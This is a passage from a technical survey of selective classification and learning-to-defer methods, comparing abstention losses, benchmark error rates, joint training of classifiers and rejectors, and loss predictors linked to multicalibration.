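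They also tested networks at coverages they had not been trained for. The network trained for 90% coverage made errors on 2.43% of the images it accepted. Raising the threshold to reach 70% coverage lowered the error rate to 0.51%. The selection head's outputs therefore ranked the accepted images, because if the outputs had all been the same, the higher threshold would have removed images at random and left the error rate unchanged. A network trained for 70% coverage did better, with an error rate of 0.32%.

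The ranking also extended to refused images. When the threshold of the network trained for 70% coverage was lowered to reach 90% coverage, its error rate on accepted images was 2.65%. Assuming its error rate on all images was about 6.8%, like that of an ordinary network, adding refused images at random would have given about 5.1%.

The gradient of the loss probably explains this ranking. The selection head's final step is a logistic function, which approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The gradient on each output is proportional to the distance between the input's loss and the cut-off, so after limited training, easy inputs have moved further towards 1 than borderline ones. On this explanation, the ranking is a by-product of incomplete training, and the loss does not give an output such as 0.8 a fixed meaning.

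### Abstention as a reserved bet

Another family of methods adds an abstention output to the classifier's own label outputs. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, based their loss on a gambler at a horse race. The gambler divides a stake of 1 among the labels and a reserve. A bet on the correct label returns o times the amount, other bets return nothing, and the reserve comes back unchanged. Training maximises the average logarithm of the return, which gives the loss

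−log(o · p_y + p_abstain),

where p_y is the output for the true label and all outputs sum to 1. A lower payoff o encourages more abstention.

With two labels, let q be the probability of the more likely one, and let o be between 1 and 2. The gambler should never bet on both labels. Moving an equal amount ε from each bet to the reserve loses oε from the winning bet and adds 2ε to the reserve, which is a gain whichever label is correct. So the whole stake goes to the more likely label and the reserve. If the reserve is b, the average logarithm is

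q · log(o − (o − 1)b) + (1 − q) · log b.

Setting its slope to zero gives b = (1 − q) · o/(o − 1). The reserve can't exceed the stake, so the best abstention output is

min(1, (1 − q) · o/(o − 1)).

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves this result for two labels. The table below gives the optimum for the four types at three payoffs.

| Payoff o | Types A and C | Type B | Type D |
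|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The abstention output is proportional to label noise until it reaches its maximum of 1. Below that maximum, multiplying it by (o − 1)/o gives the error rate of the best possible answer. At a payoff of 1.9, one trained network could be used to recover the noise level of all four types and to choose any coverage. A SelectiveNet at its optimum would allow neither. But type C gets the same abstention output as type A, so the output contains no information about the mistakes of the fixed classifier in the example.

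With more than two labels and a payoff above 2, the best abstention output follows label noise less closely. Ziyin and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network used a payoff of 2.2. At that payoff, if an image is equally likely to have either of two labels, betting half the stake on each guarantees a return of 1.1 times the stake, so the best abstention output is 0. If one label has a probability of 0.70 and three others have 0.10 each, the best abstention output is 0.55. The system would refuse the second image before the first, even though the best answer is wrong 30% of the time on the second and 50% of the time on the first.

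Training can also fail to reach the optimum. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with payoffs below 6.3 from the start learned to abstain on every input. Ziyin and colleagues avoided this by using ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data.

A real abstention output can also reflect individual training examples. In one experiment, *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* corrupted 80% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained with cross-entropy fitted all the corrupted labels and classified 19% of test images correctly. One trained with the gambler's loss fitted only about 30% of the training labels and classified 76% of test images correctly. Its abstention outputs were mostly low for training images with correct labels and high for those with corrupted ones. Since the corruption was random, nothing in an image reveals whether its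 label is wrong, so the network must have learned which particular images had corrupted labels, and this knowledge can't carry over to new images.

### Self-Adaptive Training

With Deep Gamblers, the payoff is the same for every example. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, instead used the network's own earlier predictions to decide how strongly each example should train the abstention output. The loss on an example with label y is

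−t · log p_y − (1 − t) · log p_abstain.

Here t starts at 1, so training begins as ordinary classification. After an initial period, t becomes a moving average of the probability the network has given the recorded label. If the network keeps giving that label a probability of about 0.3, t falls towards 0.3, and most of the weight moves to abstention. The initial period can be long. Rabanser and Papernot, for example, used plain cross-entropy for half of training.

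For one example with a fixed t, the best outputs are t for the label and 1 − t for abstention. The abstention output therefore has a graded target, which depends on how well this network has fitted the example so far. This ties abstention to the model more closely than Deep Gamblers does, but the target measures doubt about the recorded label rather than how often the network's own answer is wrong. When the network correctly classifies a mislabelled image, t is low and training raises the abstention output.

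### The early results

Researchers first compared these methods with *softmax response*, which applies a confidence threshold to an ordinary network. Huang and colleagues collected the error rates for CIFAR-10.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
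| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

At 80% coverage of the 10,000 test images, SelectiveNet made about 69 errors and softmax response about 84. The gap was larger on a dataset of cat and dog photographs, where the error rate at 80% coverage was 0.35% for SelectiveNet and 0.68% for softmax response.

These comparisons changed both how the researchers trained the network and which score they used to select images, so a lower error rate could come from a better classifier, a better ranking or both. Ziyin and colleagues had already argued that their method helped mainly by improving the network's internal features, not through the learned abstention score. When they ranked MNIST images by the largest label probability in the same network, the refused images were almost always the same as those refused using the abstention score.

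### Keeping the network and discarding the head

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, separated the two effects. They trained networks with each of the three methods, then ranked images by the largest label probability instead of by the selection head or abstention output. Their main test used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The table gives each network's error rates under both rankings.

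| Training method | All images | 80% coverage, own score | 80% coverage, top probability | 50% coverage, own score | 50% coverage, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 14.32% | none | 4.99% | none | 1.08% |
| SelectiveNet | 13.77% | 6.00% | 4.47% | 1.05% | 0.85% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.49% | 5.21% | 4.52% | 1.55% | 1.31% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 13.58% | 5.20% | 4.46% | 1.18% | 0.88% |

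At 80% coverage, an ordinary network that selected inputs by their top probability had an error rate of 4.99%. SelectiveNet's training improved the classifier, which reduced the error rate to 4.47% with the same selection rule. Using SelectiveNet's selection head instead raised it to 6.00%, more than cancelling the improvement. At this coverage, the ordinary network had a lower error rate than all three specialised methods when they used their own scores.

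The head still contained a lot of information. If it had refused images at random, the error rate would have stayed near 13.77%. The result shows only that its ranking was worse than the classifier's own confidence. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether combining the two scores would do better than confidence alone, so the head may still have detected some errors that the confidence missed. (Whether a learned score can do so in principle is the subject of a later section.)

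The advantage of the top probability also appeared on other datasets, but its size varied. For Self-Adaptive Training at 80% coverage, selecting by top probability lowered the error rate from 7.99% to 6.57% on Food101, a set of food photographs, but only from 26.86% to 26.39% on Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car. Adding a small loss term that rewards confident predictions reduced the Stanford Cars error rate to 20.87%. Much of that gain came from a better classifier, since the error rate on all images also fell, from 37.68% to 32.49%.

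The appendix to Feng and colleagues' paper contains an exception to the advantage they describe as consistent across all coverages and datasets. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers' abstention score did slightly better than the top probability at every coverage they tested below 100% except 90%. At 70% coverage, the error rate was 0.30% with the abstention score and 0.43% with the top probability, or about 21 and 30 errors among 7,000 images. Feng and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a conclusion.

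SelectiveNet also failed at low coverage targets. When Feng and colleagues trained it for 20% coverage on ImageNet-100, it was wrong on 48.87% of accepted images, and at 10% it was wrong on 99%, which is chance level with 100 classes. Selecting images by their top class probability instead didn't help, so the prediction head had failed. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network can ignore most training images with little increase in the loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv had added the auxiliary head to prevent this, so if the suggestion is right, that head was not enough.

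### A larger benchmark

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. At each coverage, the top 8 to 14 methods had no statistically significant differences among them. The method with the best average rank was always an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks, scored by the average of their top probabilities.

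The results from Pugnana and colleagues give some support to Feng and colleagues. SelectiveNet with its own selection head did significantly worse than the leading methods in at least one comparison, as did Deep Gamblers. SelectiveNet ranked by top probability did not do significantly worse in any comparison, but a version that also had the extra confidence term did in at least one. Self-Adaptive Training stayed in the leading group even with its own abstention score. However, Pugnana and colleagues tuned SelectiveNet's settings at only three of their seven target coverages, to save computing time.

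The benchmark also shows that a loss with a more informative optimum doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Franc and colleagues' loss regression, whose optimum is the fixed classifier's error probability, was one of the two worst methods on datasets with more than two classes. Pugnana and colleagues divided each error rate by that of always guessing the most common class. For loss regression, this ratio was 0.256 at both 99% and 70% coverage, so refusing more inputs didn't help on average. For softmax response, it fell from 0.197 to 0.127. Loss regression uses half of the training data for the classifier and half for the error score, which may explain part of the difference.

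Selection heads may also learn which class an input probably belongs to. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on seven datasets where the rarer of two classes made up at most a quarter of the examples. With SelectiveNet at 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of accepted inputs was 37.5% of its share of the full data, the lowest ratio of any method. At that ratio, if 20% of all patients had a disease, only 7.5% of accepted patients would have it. Some of this reduction may be correct, since a classifier is often less certain about rare cases, and the ratio fell below 50% for 11 of the 18 methods.

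### Training the head to match the classifier's confidence

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, agree with Feng and colleagues that SelectiveNet's selection head often conflicts with the classifier's confidence. They found that the selection head accepted some images where the prediction head had low confidence and was wrong, and rejected others where it had high confidence and was right. They trace the problem to the training data. The selection head learns which inputs are hard from the prediction head's training losses, but modern networks can fit nearly all their training images. If ℓ(x) is close to zero for almost every image, the slope of the loss hardly differs between images, even for the kinds that the network will often get wrong later.

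Instead of discarding the head, Mishra and colleagues add a term to SelectiveNet's loss:

μ · (g(x) − s(x))²,

where s(x) is the top label probability, sometimes raised to a power, and μ is a weight. This changes the optimum from a partition to a graded score. If we again hold the prediction head fixed and set the slope with respect to g(x) to zero, the best output is

g(x) = s(x) + (K − ℓ(x)) / (2μC),

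limited to the range from 0 to 1, where K is the cut-off from the original loss. The output is the classifier's confidence, adjusted upwards for inputs with a loss below the cut-off and downwards for the rest.

On type C, where the classifier is 90% confident but nearly always wrong, the high loss would reduce the selection output. But on a memorised training set the losses are nearly equal, so the adjustment is almost the same for every input and the head learns little more than a copy of the classifier's confidence. Mishra and colleagues report better selective accuracy than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and Stanford Cars. Part of this gain may come from the classifier, because the added term also trains the prediction head and moves its top probability towards the selection output.

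## What changes when a limited classifier and rejector are trained together?

The optima in earlier sections mostly depend on the assumption that the classifier can give the best available answer to every input. Under that assumption, the rejector doesn't affect which classifier is best. A real classifier comes from a limited family of functions, such as linear functions or networks of a certain size, so fitting some inputs better may mean fitting others worse. The best classifier then depends on which inputs the rejector refuses, because errors on those inputs do no harm.

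### Two groups and one straight line

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of inputs and a classifier and rejector that can each draw only a straight boundary. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly. No straight line can do so, because some of the labels are divided by a complicated curve and others overlap and can be separated only with the expert's extra information. In the smaller group, a straight line works well. A classifier trained alone minimises its average error over both groups and will probably fit neither. In the best joint solution, the classifier fits the smaller group and the rejector sends the larger one to the expert.

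In a simpler version, 60% of X-rays come from site 1 and 40% from site 2, and half of the X-rays at each site contain a certain marking. At site 1, a classifier that answers "disease" when the marking is present and "healthy" when it is absent is right 90% of the time. At site 2, the same rule is always wrong. The classifier can use only the marking, but the rejector can use the site. The expert is always right at site 1 and right half the time at site 2.

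| Classifier's rule | Right at site 1 | Right at site 2 | Right overall | Best deferral | Whole system right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking means disease | 90% | 0% | 54% | both sites | 80% |
| Marking means healthy | 10% | 100% | 46% | site 1 only | 100% |

Trained alone, the classifier learns that the marking means disease. The expert is better than this classifier at both sites, so the best rejector defers every case. In the best joint solution, the classifier learns the opposite rule, which is less accurate overall but lets the system as a whole make no errors.

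### An allocation of work

In the joint solution, deferring X-rays from site 1 is correct, since the classifier gets only 10% of them right. But the classifier is bad at site 1 because the expert handles those X-rays. The rejector has partly shaped where the classifier does well or badly, so its output divides work between the classifier and the expert as much as it describes the reliability of a finished model.

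The best joint solution can even defer inputs to an expert who is less accurate on them than the classifier could be. If the expert were right only 85% of the time at site 1, the best joint solution would still defer site 1, for a system accuracy of 91%. The classifier could learn a rule that is right 90% of the time there, but it would then fail at site 2. A more flexible classifier that used the site as well as the marking would answer everything and be right 94% of the time. With unlimited functions, the joint target depended only on the labels and the expert, but with a limited classifier it also depends on what the classifier's family can fit.

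In *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapt an example by Bansal and others with 35 points and a linear classifier. The most accurate line classifies 24 points correctly, but the system must pass 20 points to a human who makes no errors to get 34 right. A line chosen to account for rejection classifies 21 correctly but needs to pass on only 15 to reach the same total.

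### A separate family for the rejector

In the *predictor-rejector framework* of *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, training chooses a classifier h and a rejector r together, each from its own family of functions. The sign of h(x) gives the answer, and the rejector refuses the input when r(x) is zero or below. Rejection by confidence is the special case r(x) = |h(x)| − γ, which refuses inputs whose scores h(x) are within γ of zero.

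This special case, a threshold on |h(x)|, is good enough if h can be any function. Setting h(x) = η(x) − 1/2 gives the best answers, and refusing when |h(x)| is at most 1/2 − c is Chow's rule with a penalty of c for refusing. Cortes and colleagues show that this can fail when h has to be linear. In their example, inputs lie on a line and the best classifier is h(x) = x − θ, but the system should refuse all inputs below some other point. Suppose that θ is 4 and the system should refuse whenever x is at most 2. An input at 0 is 4 units from the classifier's boundary, so any confidence threshold that refuses it also refuses everything between 0 and 8. The rejector r(x) = x − 2 is also linear and refuses the right inputs. No threshold on |h(x)| can match it, because distance from the boundary is a poor guide to error here.

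Treating refusal as an extra class can also be restrictive. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* describes a disc in which one line separates coin-toss labels from predictable ones, and another line separates the two predictable labels. A linear classifier and a separate linear rejector solve this exactly. If the label scores are f₁ and −f₁ and the refusal score is f₂, all linear, the system refuses where f₂ ≥ |f₁|. That region is generally a wedge and not one side of a line. (The example gives every linear score the same steepness. Without that limit, a very steep refusal score could make the wedge almost indistinguishable from one side of a line.)

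A separate rejector doesn't necessarily learn a graded score. Cortes and colleagues derived the optimum of one of their hinge-based losses when the classifier and rejector can be any functions. At a refusal cost of 0.25, the optimal rejector r is 0.5 on types A and C of the four-type example and −0.75 on types B and D, so its value only distinguishes the accepted region from the refused one.

### Why a consistent loss can miss a perfect pair

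Consistency, as used so far, concerns the best function of any kind, whereas *realizable H-consistency* concerns a particular family of functions, H. A loss has this property if, whenever some classifier and rejector in H make no errors together, minimising the loss within H also gives a pair that makes no errors. In deferral, the pair may avoid errors by deferring some inputs to the expert. For abstention, Cortes and colleagues used a narrower version in which the error-free pair must also answer every input.

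Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, showed that the extra-class and one-vs-all losses lack this property, although both are consistent. For the extra-class loss, we can see why by splitting it into parts. Let q_y be the probability of the true label once we set the deferral output aside and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The loss is then

−log q_y − log(1 − p_defer) − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

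The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on every example, including those deferred to the expert. If the deferral output can adjust freely, the classifier learns what it would have learned if trained alone, because the other two terms don't constrain it.

In the two-site example, the classifier therefore learns to predict disease from the marking with 54% confidence. At site 1, the top label output is 0.27 and the deferral output is 0.50, so the system defers. At site 2, these outputs are 0.36 and 0.33, so the system answers and is always wrong. Overall, the system is right 60% of the time, although always deferring would make it right 80% of the time and there is a classifier-rejector pair that would always be right.

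Mozannar and Sontag found this problem with their own loss. They generated 200 random versions of the two-group problem, each with ten features and 1,000 training examples, and weighted the label term by α on examples the expert got right. With α = 1, which is the original loss, the system only matched a baseline that trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately. With α = 0, it was 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the baseline and about as accurate as a system that was given each training example's group.

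Although the loss with α = 0 can be better for a limited family, it isn't consistent and can be worse for an unlimited one. At an input where the expert's accuracy is a, the deferral output has weight a and all the labels together have weight 1 − a. With unlimited functions, the system therefore defers whenever the expert is right at least half the time. On the four types, it would always defer and be right 75% of the time, compared with 83.75% for the joint optimum.

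### Losses that find the perfect pair

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that doesn't require the classifier to fit examples that the expert gets right:

−2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_defer).

When the expert is wrong, only raising the true label's output lowers the loss. When the expert is right, raising the deferral output lowers the loss just as much, so the network can rely entirely on deferral. In the two-site example, the loss approaches zero if the system defers on site 1 cases with near certainty and confidently applies the "marking means healthy" rule at site 2.

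They proved that this loss is realizable H-consistent for any family closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all of a member's scores by a constant gives another member. Linear functions and common types of neural network qualify. If a pair makes no errors, multiplying its scores by ever larger constants pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1 and its loss towards zero. Since the loss is never smaller than the true error, only pairs with almost no errors can have a loss close to zero.

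This guarantee covers the decisions but constrains the scores very little. In the two-site example, larger scores always lower the loss, so no finite scores are optimal. The classifier's label scores don't depend on the site, so its confidence also approaches 100% at site 1, where 90% of its answers would be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues warn that the classifier may do badly on deferred inputs, possibly across much of the data. They suggest adding an ordinary cross-entropy loss on all examples, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

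Their loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a local minimum. A convex alternative is unlikely, because they proved that even when a perfect pair of linear functions exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. On artificial data with a perfect linear pair, their loss and an exact but slow search both reached nearly zero error, while none of the earlier methods did. On artificial data where the best achievable error was 7.5%, the exact search got 11.2%, their loss 17.8% and the extra-class loss 21.4%.

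Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that it is consistent if the expert's answer is a fixed function of x. In that case, the scores are even less informative. Suppose the expert always answers 1 on type B, where label 1 has probability 0.70. The loss is lowest when the output for label 0 is 0.30 and the outputs for label 1 and deferral sum to 0.70. Any split of that 0.70 is optimal, so the deferral output could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

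The proof doesn't cover general deferral costs, and an expert with information beyond x amounts to such a cost. The loss can then lead to wrong decisions even when the classifier and rejector can be any functions. If two labels are equally likely and the expert is right 60% of the time on each, the outputs that minimize the loss are 0.40 for each label and 0.20 for deferral. The system therefore answers instead of deferring, and is right half the time.

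Mao and colleagues replace the logarithm with other functions. The version based on mean absolute error has both kinds of consistency for any deferral cost. With one expert, this version is the linear loss that did very badly in the CIFAR-10 experiments in the section on deferral. Having both kinds of consistency therefore doesn't ensure that training succeeds.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable H-consistency to several experts and to rejectors for a fixed classifier. With several experts, their proof requires a condition that rules out the logarithm. For a fixed classifier, a perfect solution is a routing rule in the rejector's family that always picks a model or expert that is right. The rejector can't change the classifier in this setting, so it only routes inputs according to what the available models and experts can already do.

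On real data, these guarantees have made little difference to accuracy. Mao and colleagues (2024) compared six losses, three of them realizable H-consistent. On CIFAR-10H, system accuracy ranged from 96.25% to 96.80%, with standard deviations of up to 0.55 points. The share of images that the classifier answered varied much more, from 64% with the extra-class loss to 77% with the mean-absolute-error version. Systems can therefore be about equally accurate while deferring at quite different rates, which is another reason not to treat a deferral as a fact about how hard the image is.

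### When the classifier can ignore the rejector

Li and colleagues argue that developers can often use *no-rejection learning*, in which they train the predictor on all the data, as if there were no rejector, and then fit a rejector to its errors. Li and colleagues' main results are for regression, where the system predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, but they extend the argument to classification.

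The key condition is *weak realizability*, which means that the predictor's family contains the best possible predictor (in classification, the Bayes classifier). The system may still make errors, because the labels may be noisy. The best possible predictor does at least as well as any other at every input, so it remains the best choice whichever inputs the rejector refuses.

The four-type example meets this condition. Label 1 is the most probable label on every type, so even a family containing only "always 0" and "always 1" includes the Bayes classifier. Training on all the data selects "always 1", and then fitting a rejector to that classifier gives the joint optimum. The two-site example fails the condition even though it has a perfect pair, because the best classifier uses the marking differently at each site. Li and colleagues argue that in the 35-point example, the conflict between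 accuracy and rejection disappears once the classifier can draw a curved boundary.

Joint training can also get stuck in a poor solution, a risk that no-rejection learning avoids. Li and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the choice of functions is unrestricted, as in SelectiveNet's self-reinforcing selection. A rejector responds to the total error, whether it comes from noise or from a predictor that could improve. If joint training began with the original classifier from the four-type example, the rejector would defer type C, and the classifier might never learn the easy answer there.

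Without weak realizability, Li and colleagues bound the extra loss in regression by the average squared distance between the learned predictor and the best possible one, plus the average error in estimating the predictor's risk. A family that nearly contains the best predictor therefore loses little. In their experiments on eight small datasets, no-rejection learning with a flexible rejector always had the lowest loss, but with simpler rejectors it often did no better than rejecting every input, so the rejector accounted for much of the gain. When the methods had to reject about 30% of inputs, no-rejection learning had a lower squared error than SelectiveNet on a concrete-strength dataset (33.35 against 45.16) but a higher one on an aircraft-noise dataset (6.55 against 4.85).

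*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) bounds the worst-case advantage of joint training over separate training, which shrinks as the classifier family grows. It measures a family's size by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The worst-case advantage is at least 1 divided by the classifier family's dimension, and at most the rejector family's dimension divided by the classifier family's. Linear classifiers with ten features have dimension 11, so there is a problem on which separate training does at least 9 percentage points worse than joint training.

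These results don't account for the difficulty of learning from limited data. In one CIFAR-10 test with 2,000 training images, all with expert answers, Mozannar and Sontag's joint system was right 70.12% of the time, compared with 62.33% for a baseline that trained two separate networks. But the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) reports that separate training has an advantage when experts have labelled only a small part of the data, because the classifier can still learn from every example with a true label.

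## Can a learned head know more about a model's errors than the model's own confidence shows?

Developers who train a classifier first can already use its confidence to decide which inputs to reject. Adding a learned error predictor, or *head*, is worthwhile only if it predicts the classifier's mistakes better than that confidence does. Gollakota and colleagues proved that, with two labels, a head can do this only if the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a way that can be detected from the head's inputs. Developers could, in principle, use those inputs to correct the probabilities instead.

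### The classifier's estimate of its own loss

Suppose a fixed classifier outputs p, its estimated probability that the label is 1. If labels really occurred with that probability, the classifier's expected loss would depend only on p. Gollakota and colleagues call this the *self-entropy* prediction. For the squared loss, (y − p)², it is

H(p) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A classifier's own estimate of its expected loss is the entropy of its output for log loss, and one minus its confidence for 0-1 loss. Rejecting by confidence therefore means relying on the classifier's estimate of its own error.

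With the confidences assumed earlier, the example's classifier outputs the true probabilities on types A, B and D. On type C, it answers 0 with 90% confidence, so p is 0.10, but the true probability of label 1 is 0.95.

| Input type | Classifier's output p | True probability of label 1 | Self-estimate of squared loss | Actual expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
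| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A *loss predictor* is a head trained by regression on labelled examples to estimate the classifier's loss on each input. Its *advantage* is the mean squared error of the self-estimate minus that of the head. A head that reproduced the last column exactly would have an advantage of 0.25 × (0.77 − 0.09)² ≈ 0.116, all of it from type C.

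### Calibration and the head's inputs

Gollakota and colleagues name the levels of access introduced earlier. A *prediction-only* head receives only p, an *input-aware* head receives p and the input, and a *representation-aware* head receives both plus an internal or external representation of the input.

A classifier is *calibrated* if, for every output v, a fraction v of the inputs with that output have label 1. The classifier in the example is not calibrated, because it outputs 0.10 only for type C inputs, and 95% of those have label 1. Even a prediction-only head can detect this error by learning that an output of 0.10 goes with a high loss.

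We can add a fifth type, E, which is 17 times as common as C. Label 1 has a probability of 0.05 on type E, and the classifier again outputs 0.10. Exactly 10% of the inputs with that output now have label 1, so the classifier is calibrated. The average squared loss on these inputs is 0.09, which matches the self-estimate, and a prediction-only head can't improve on it. An input-aware head that distinguishes C from E can still estimate a loss of 0.77 on C and 0.05 on E.

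*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and others introduced in 2018 as a fairness requirement, rules out this kind of failure. It requires calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. A family of weighting functions c defines the groups. For example, one function might equal 1 on type C and 0 elsewhere. The *multicalibration error* is the largest value of |E[(y − p) · c]| over the family.

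A prediction-only head can have an advantage over the model's own confidence only if the model is miscalibrated. An input-aware head can have one only if the model is not multicalibrated on groups that depend on p and the input. For a representation-aware head, the groups may also depend on the representation.

### Why an advantage reveals a flaw

For squared loss, the proof takes a few lines. Whichever label occurs,

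(y − p)² = H(p) + (y − p)(1 − 2p),

where 1 − 2p is the slope of H. The second term is the amount by which the self-estimate misses the actual loss. If d is the head's estimate minus the self-estimate, expanding the squares gives

advantage = 2 E[(y − p)(1 − 2p)d] − E[d²].

The last term can only lower the advantage, so if we set c = (1 − 2p)d, then E[(y − p) · c] must be at least half the advantage. The head's disagreement with the self-estimate therefore gives a weighting function that shows where the classifier's calibration fails.

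For the converse, suppose that E[(y − p)(1 − 2p)d] equals some α above zero. Consider a new head that adds α · d to the self-estimate. Its advantage is 2α² − α²E[d²], which is at least α² because d lies between −1 and 1. Putting the two directions together gives the theorem:

½ · (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage).

The weighting functions are those of the form (1 − 2p)d. On the right-hand side, the family of heads must also include mixtures of each head with the self-estimate. On the four types, the accurate head's weighting function gives a violation of 0.116, which lies between half the head's advantage (0.058) and the square root of that advantage (0.34).

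The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 1/2, which creates a blind spot. The squared loss there is 1/4 whichever label occurs, so the self-estimate is always exact. If a classifier output 1/2 on every type A input, its probability would be wrong by 0.45, but no head trained on squared loss could detect the error. The signal is also weak near 1/2. If label 1 had a probability of 0.90 on type D, the classifier's output of 0.55 would be wrong by 0.35, but its expected loss would differ from the self-estimate by only 0.035. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several losses that have blind spots at different values of p.

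A head trained on recorded errors, as in Franc and colleagues' loss regression, avoids the problem. Under 0-1 loss, the slope is 1 when p is below 1/2 and −1 when it is above, so a mistake in the probability changes the estimated error rate by the same amount. If a classifier answered 1 on type A with 50% confidence, its estimated error would be 0.50 and its actual error 0.05, and this head could learn the difference.

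Gollakota and colleagues trained input-aware loss predictors for several kinds of classifier. The predictors' advantage tended to grow with the classifier's multicalibration error, and it was larger on subgroups where calibration was worse. This relationship is much tighter than the theorem alone requires. For a multicalibration error of 0.10, the theorem guarantees only that some head in the larger family has an advantage of at least 0.01, and it allows an advantage of up to 0.20. The experiments therefore support using ordinary regression on a model's losses as a practical way to audit its probabilities.

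### What the head learns on type C

With two labels, we can convert an accurate loss estimate back into a label probability. If L is the expected squared loss at an input, rearranging the identity gives

η = p + (L − H(p)) / (1 − 2p).

On type C this is 0.10 + 0.68/0.80 = 0.95. Instead of refusing type C, a hospital with this head could replace the classifier's output with 0.95, answer 1, and be right on 95% of those inputs. The corrected self-estimate would be accurate, and the head would lose its advantage. The head had learned a fact about the labels that the classifier's output had got wrong, and this was all it added to the classifier's confidence.

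A classifier can have a correctable flaw in its confidence even when its answer is the best one. If it output 0.95 for label 1 on inputs where that label had a probability of 0.60, label 1 would still be the best answer, but the confidence would be too high. At a refusal cost of 0.25, the system would accept inputs that it should refuse. A head could detect this, but correcting p would also solve the problem, because a simple confidence threshold would then make the right decision.

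With more labels, an error estimate is less useful for improving the answer. Suppose a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while the true probabilities are 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475. If a head correctly estimates a 95% chance of error, switching to either of the other labels would raise the chance of a right answer from 5% to 47.5%. But the head would give the same estimate if the true probabilities were 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. One of the other labels would then be right 90% of the time, and the hospital couldn't tell which one from the head's output alone.

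### Two heads on one network

Some networks have one head that predicts the label and another that predicts the loss, both using the same internal features. For classification, Gollakota and colleagues' theorem implies that, after training, either the loss head has little advantage over the self-estimate, or its output identifies a multicalibration violation in the label head. They consider the first outcome better because it means the label head has already used what the loss head could find.

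They think the second head may still be useful, because it may affect the features that the network learns and expose flaws during training that the label head then corrects. They compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to detect artificial images while the generator learns to produce them. By the end of training, the discriminator ideally can no longer tell artificial images from real ones, but it has improved the generator. This would fit the finding by Feng and colleagues that selection methods did better because of better classifiers, not because of their selection mechanisms, although a selection head is trained on a different target from a loss predictor.

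Correcting the classifier can also remove the need to train a separate head for each loss, which is useful in a hospital, for example, where departments may care about different losses. Gollakota and colleagues proved that standard methods for multicalibration can produce one classifier whose self-estimates do about as well as the best loss predictor in a chosen family. The same classifier works for every proper loss (one minimised, on average, by predicting the true probability) that doesn't change too steeply.

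### Where a separate head still helps

A head can have information that the classifier never received. Suppose half of the patients with type B X-rays have a fever, and label 1 has a probability of 0.95 with fever and 0.45 without. The image classifier's output of 0.70 is the best possible from the image alone. A head that also received the patient's temperature could estimate an error rate of 5% for patients with fever and 55% for those without. More training on the same images could not improve the classifier's answers, but a system that used the temperature could improve them by changing them to 0 for patients without fever. Gollakota and colleagues also mention heads that use features from CLIP, a large image-and-text model, to audit another classifier.

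Limits on computation also matter, because the theorem concerns a particular family of heads. A classifier can pass every test that small heads could carry out and still have flaws that a larger head would find. A small head can also be the practical choice when a hospital can't retrain a vendor's model.

The dilemma doesn't arise when the model provides no estimate of its own loss. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities supply one automatically, but a model that outlines objects in an image may not. A regression model that outputs a single number may not either. In these cases, a second head provides information that the first does not.

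### The distance to a perfect ranking

A loss predictor's advantage measures how accurate its loss estimates are, but a rejector with a coverage target only needs to rank inputs in the right order. Rabanser and Papernot measure the ranking directly. They compare it with an ideal system that accepts every example the classifier gets right before any it gets wrong. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the ideal system's accuracy on accepted inputs is 100% at any coverage c up to a, and a/c at higher coverage. The *selective-classification gap* at a given coverage is the ideal system's accuracy on accepted inputs minus the actual system's.

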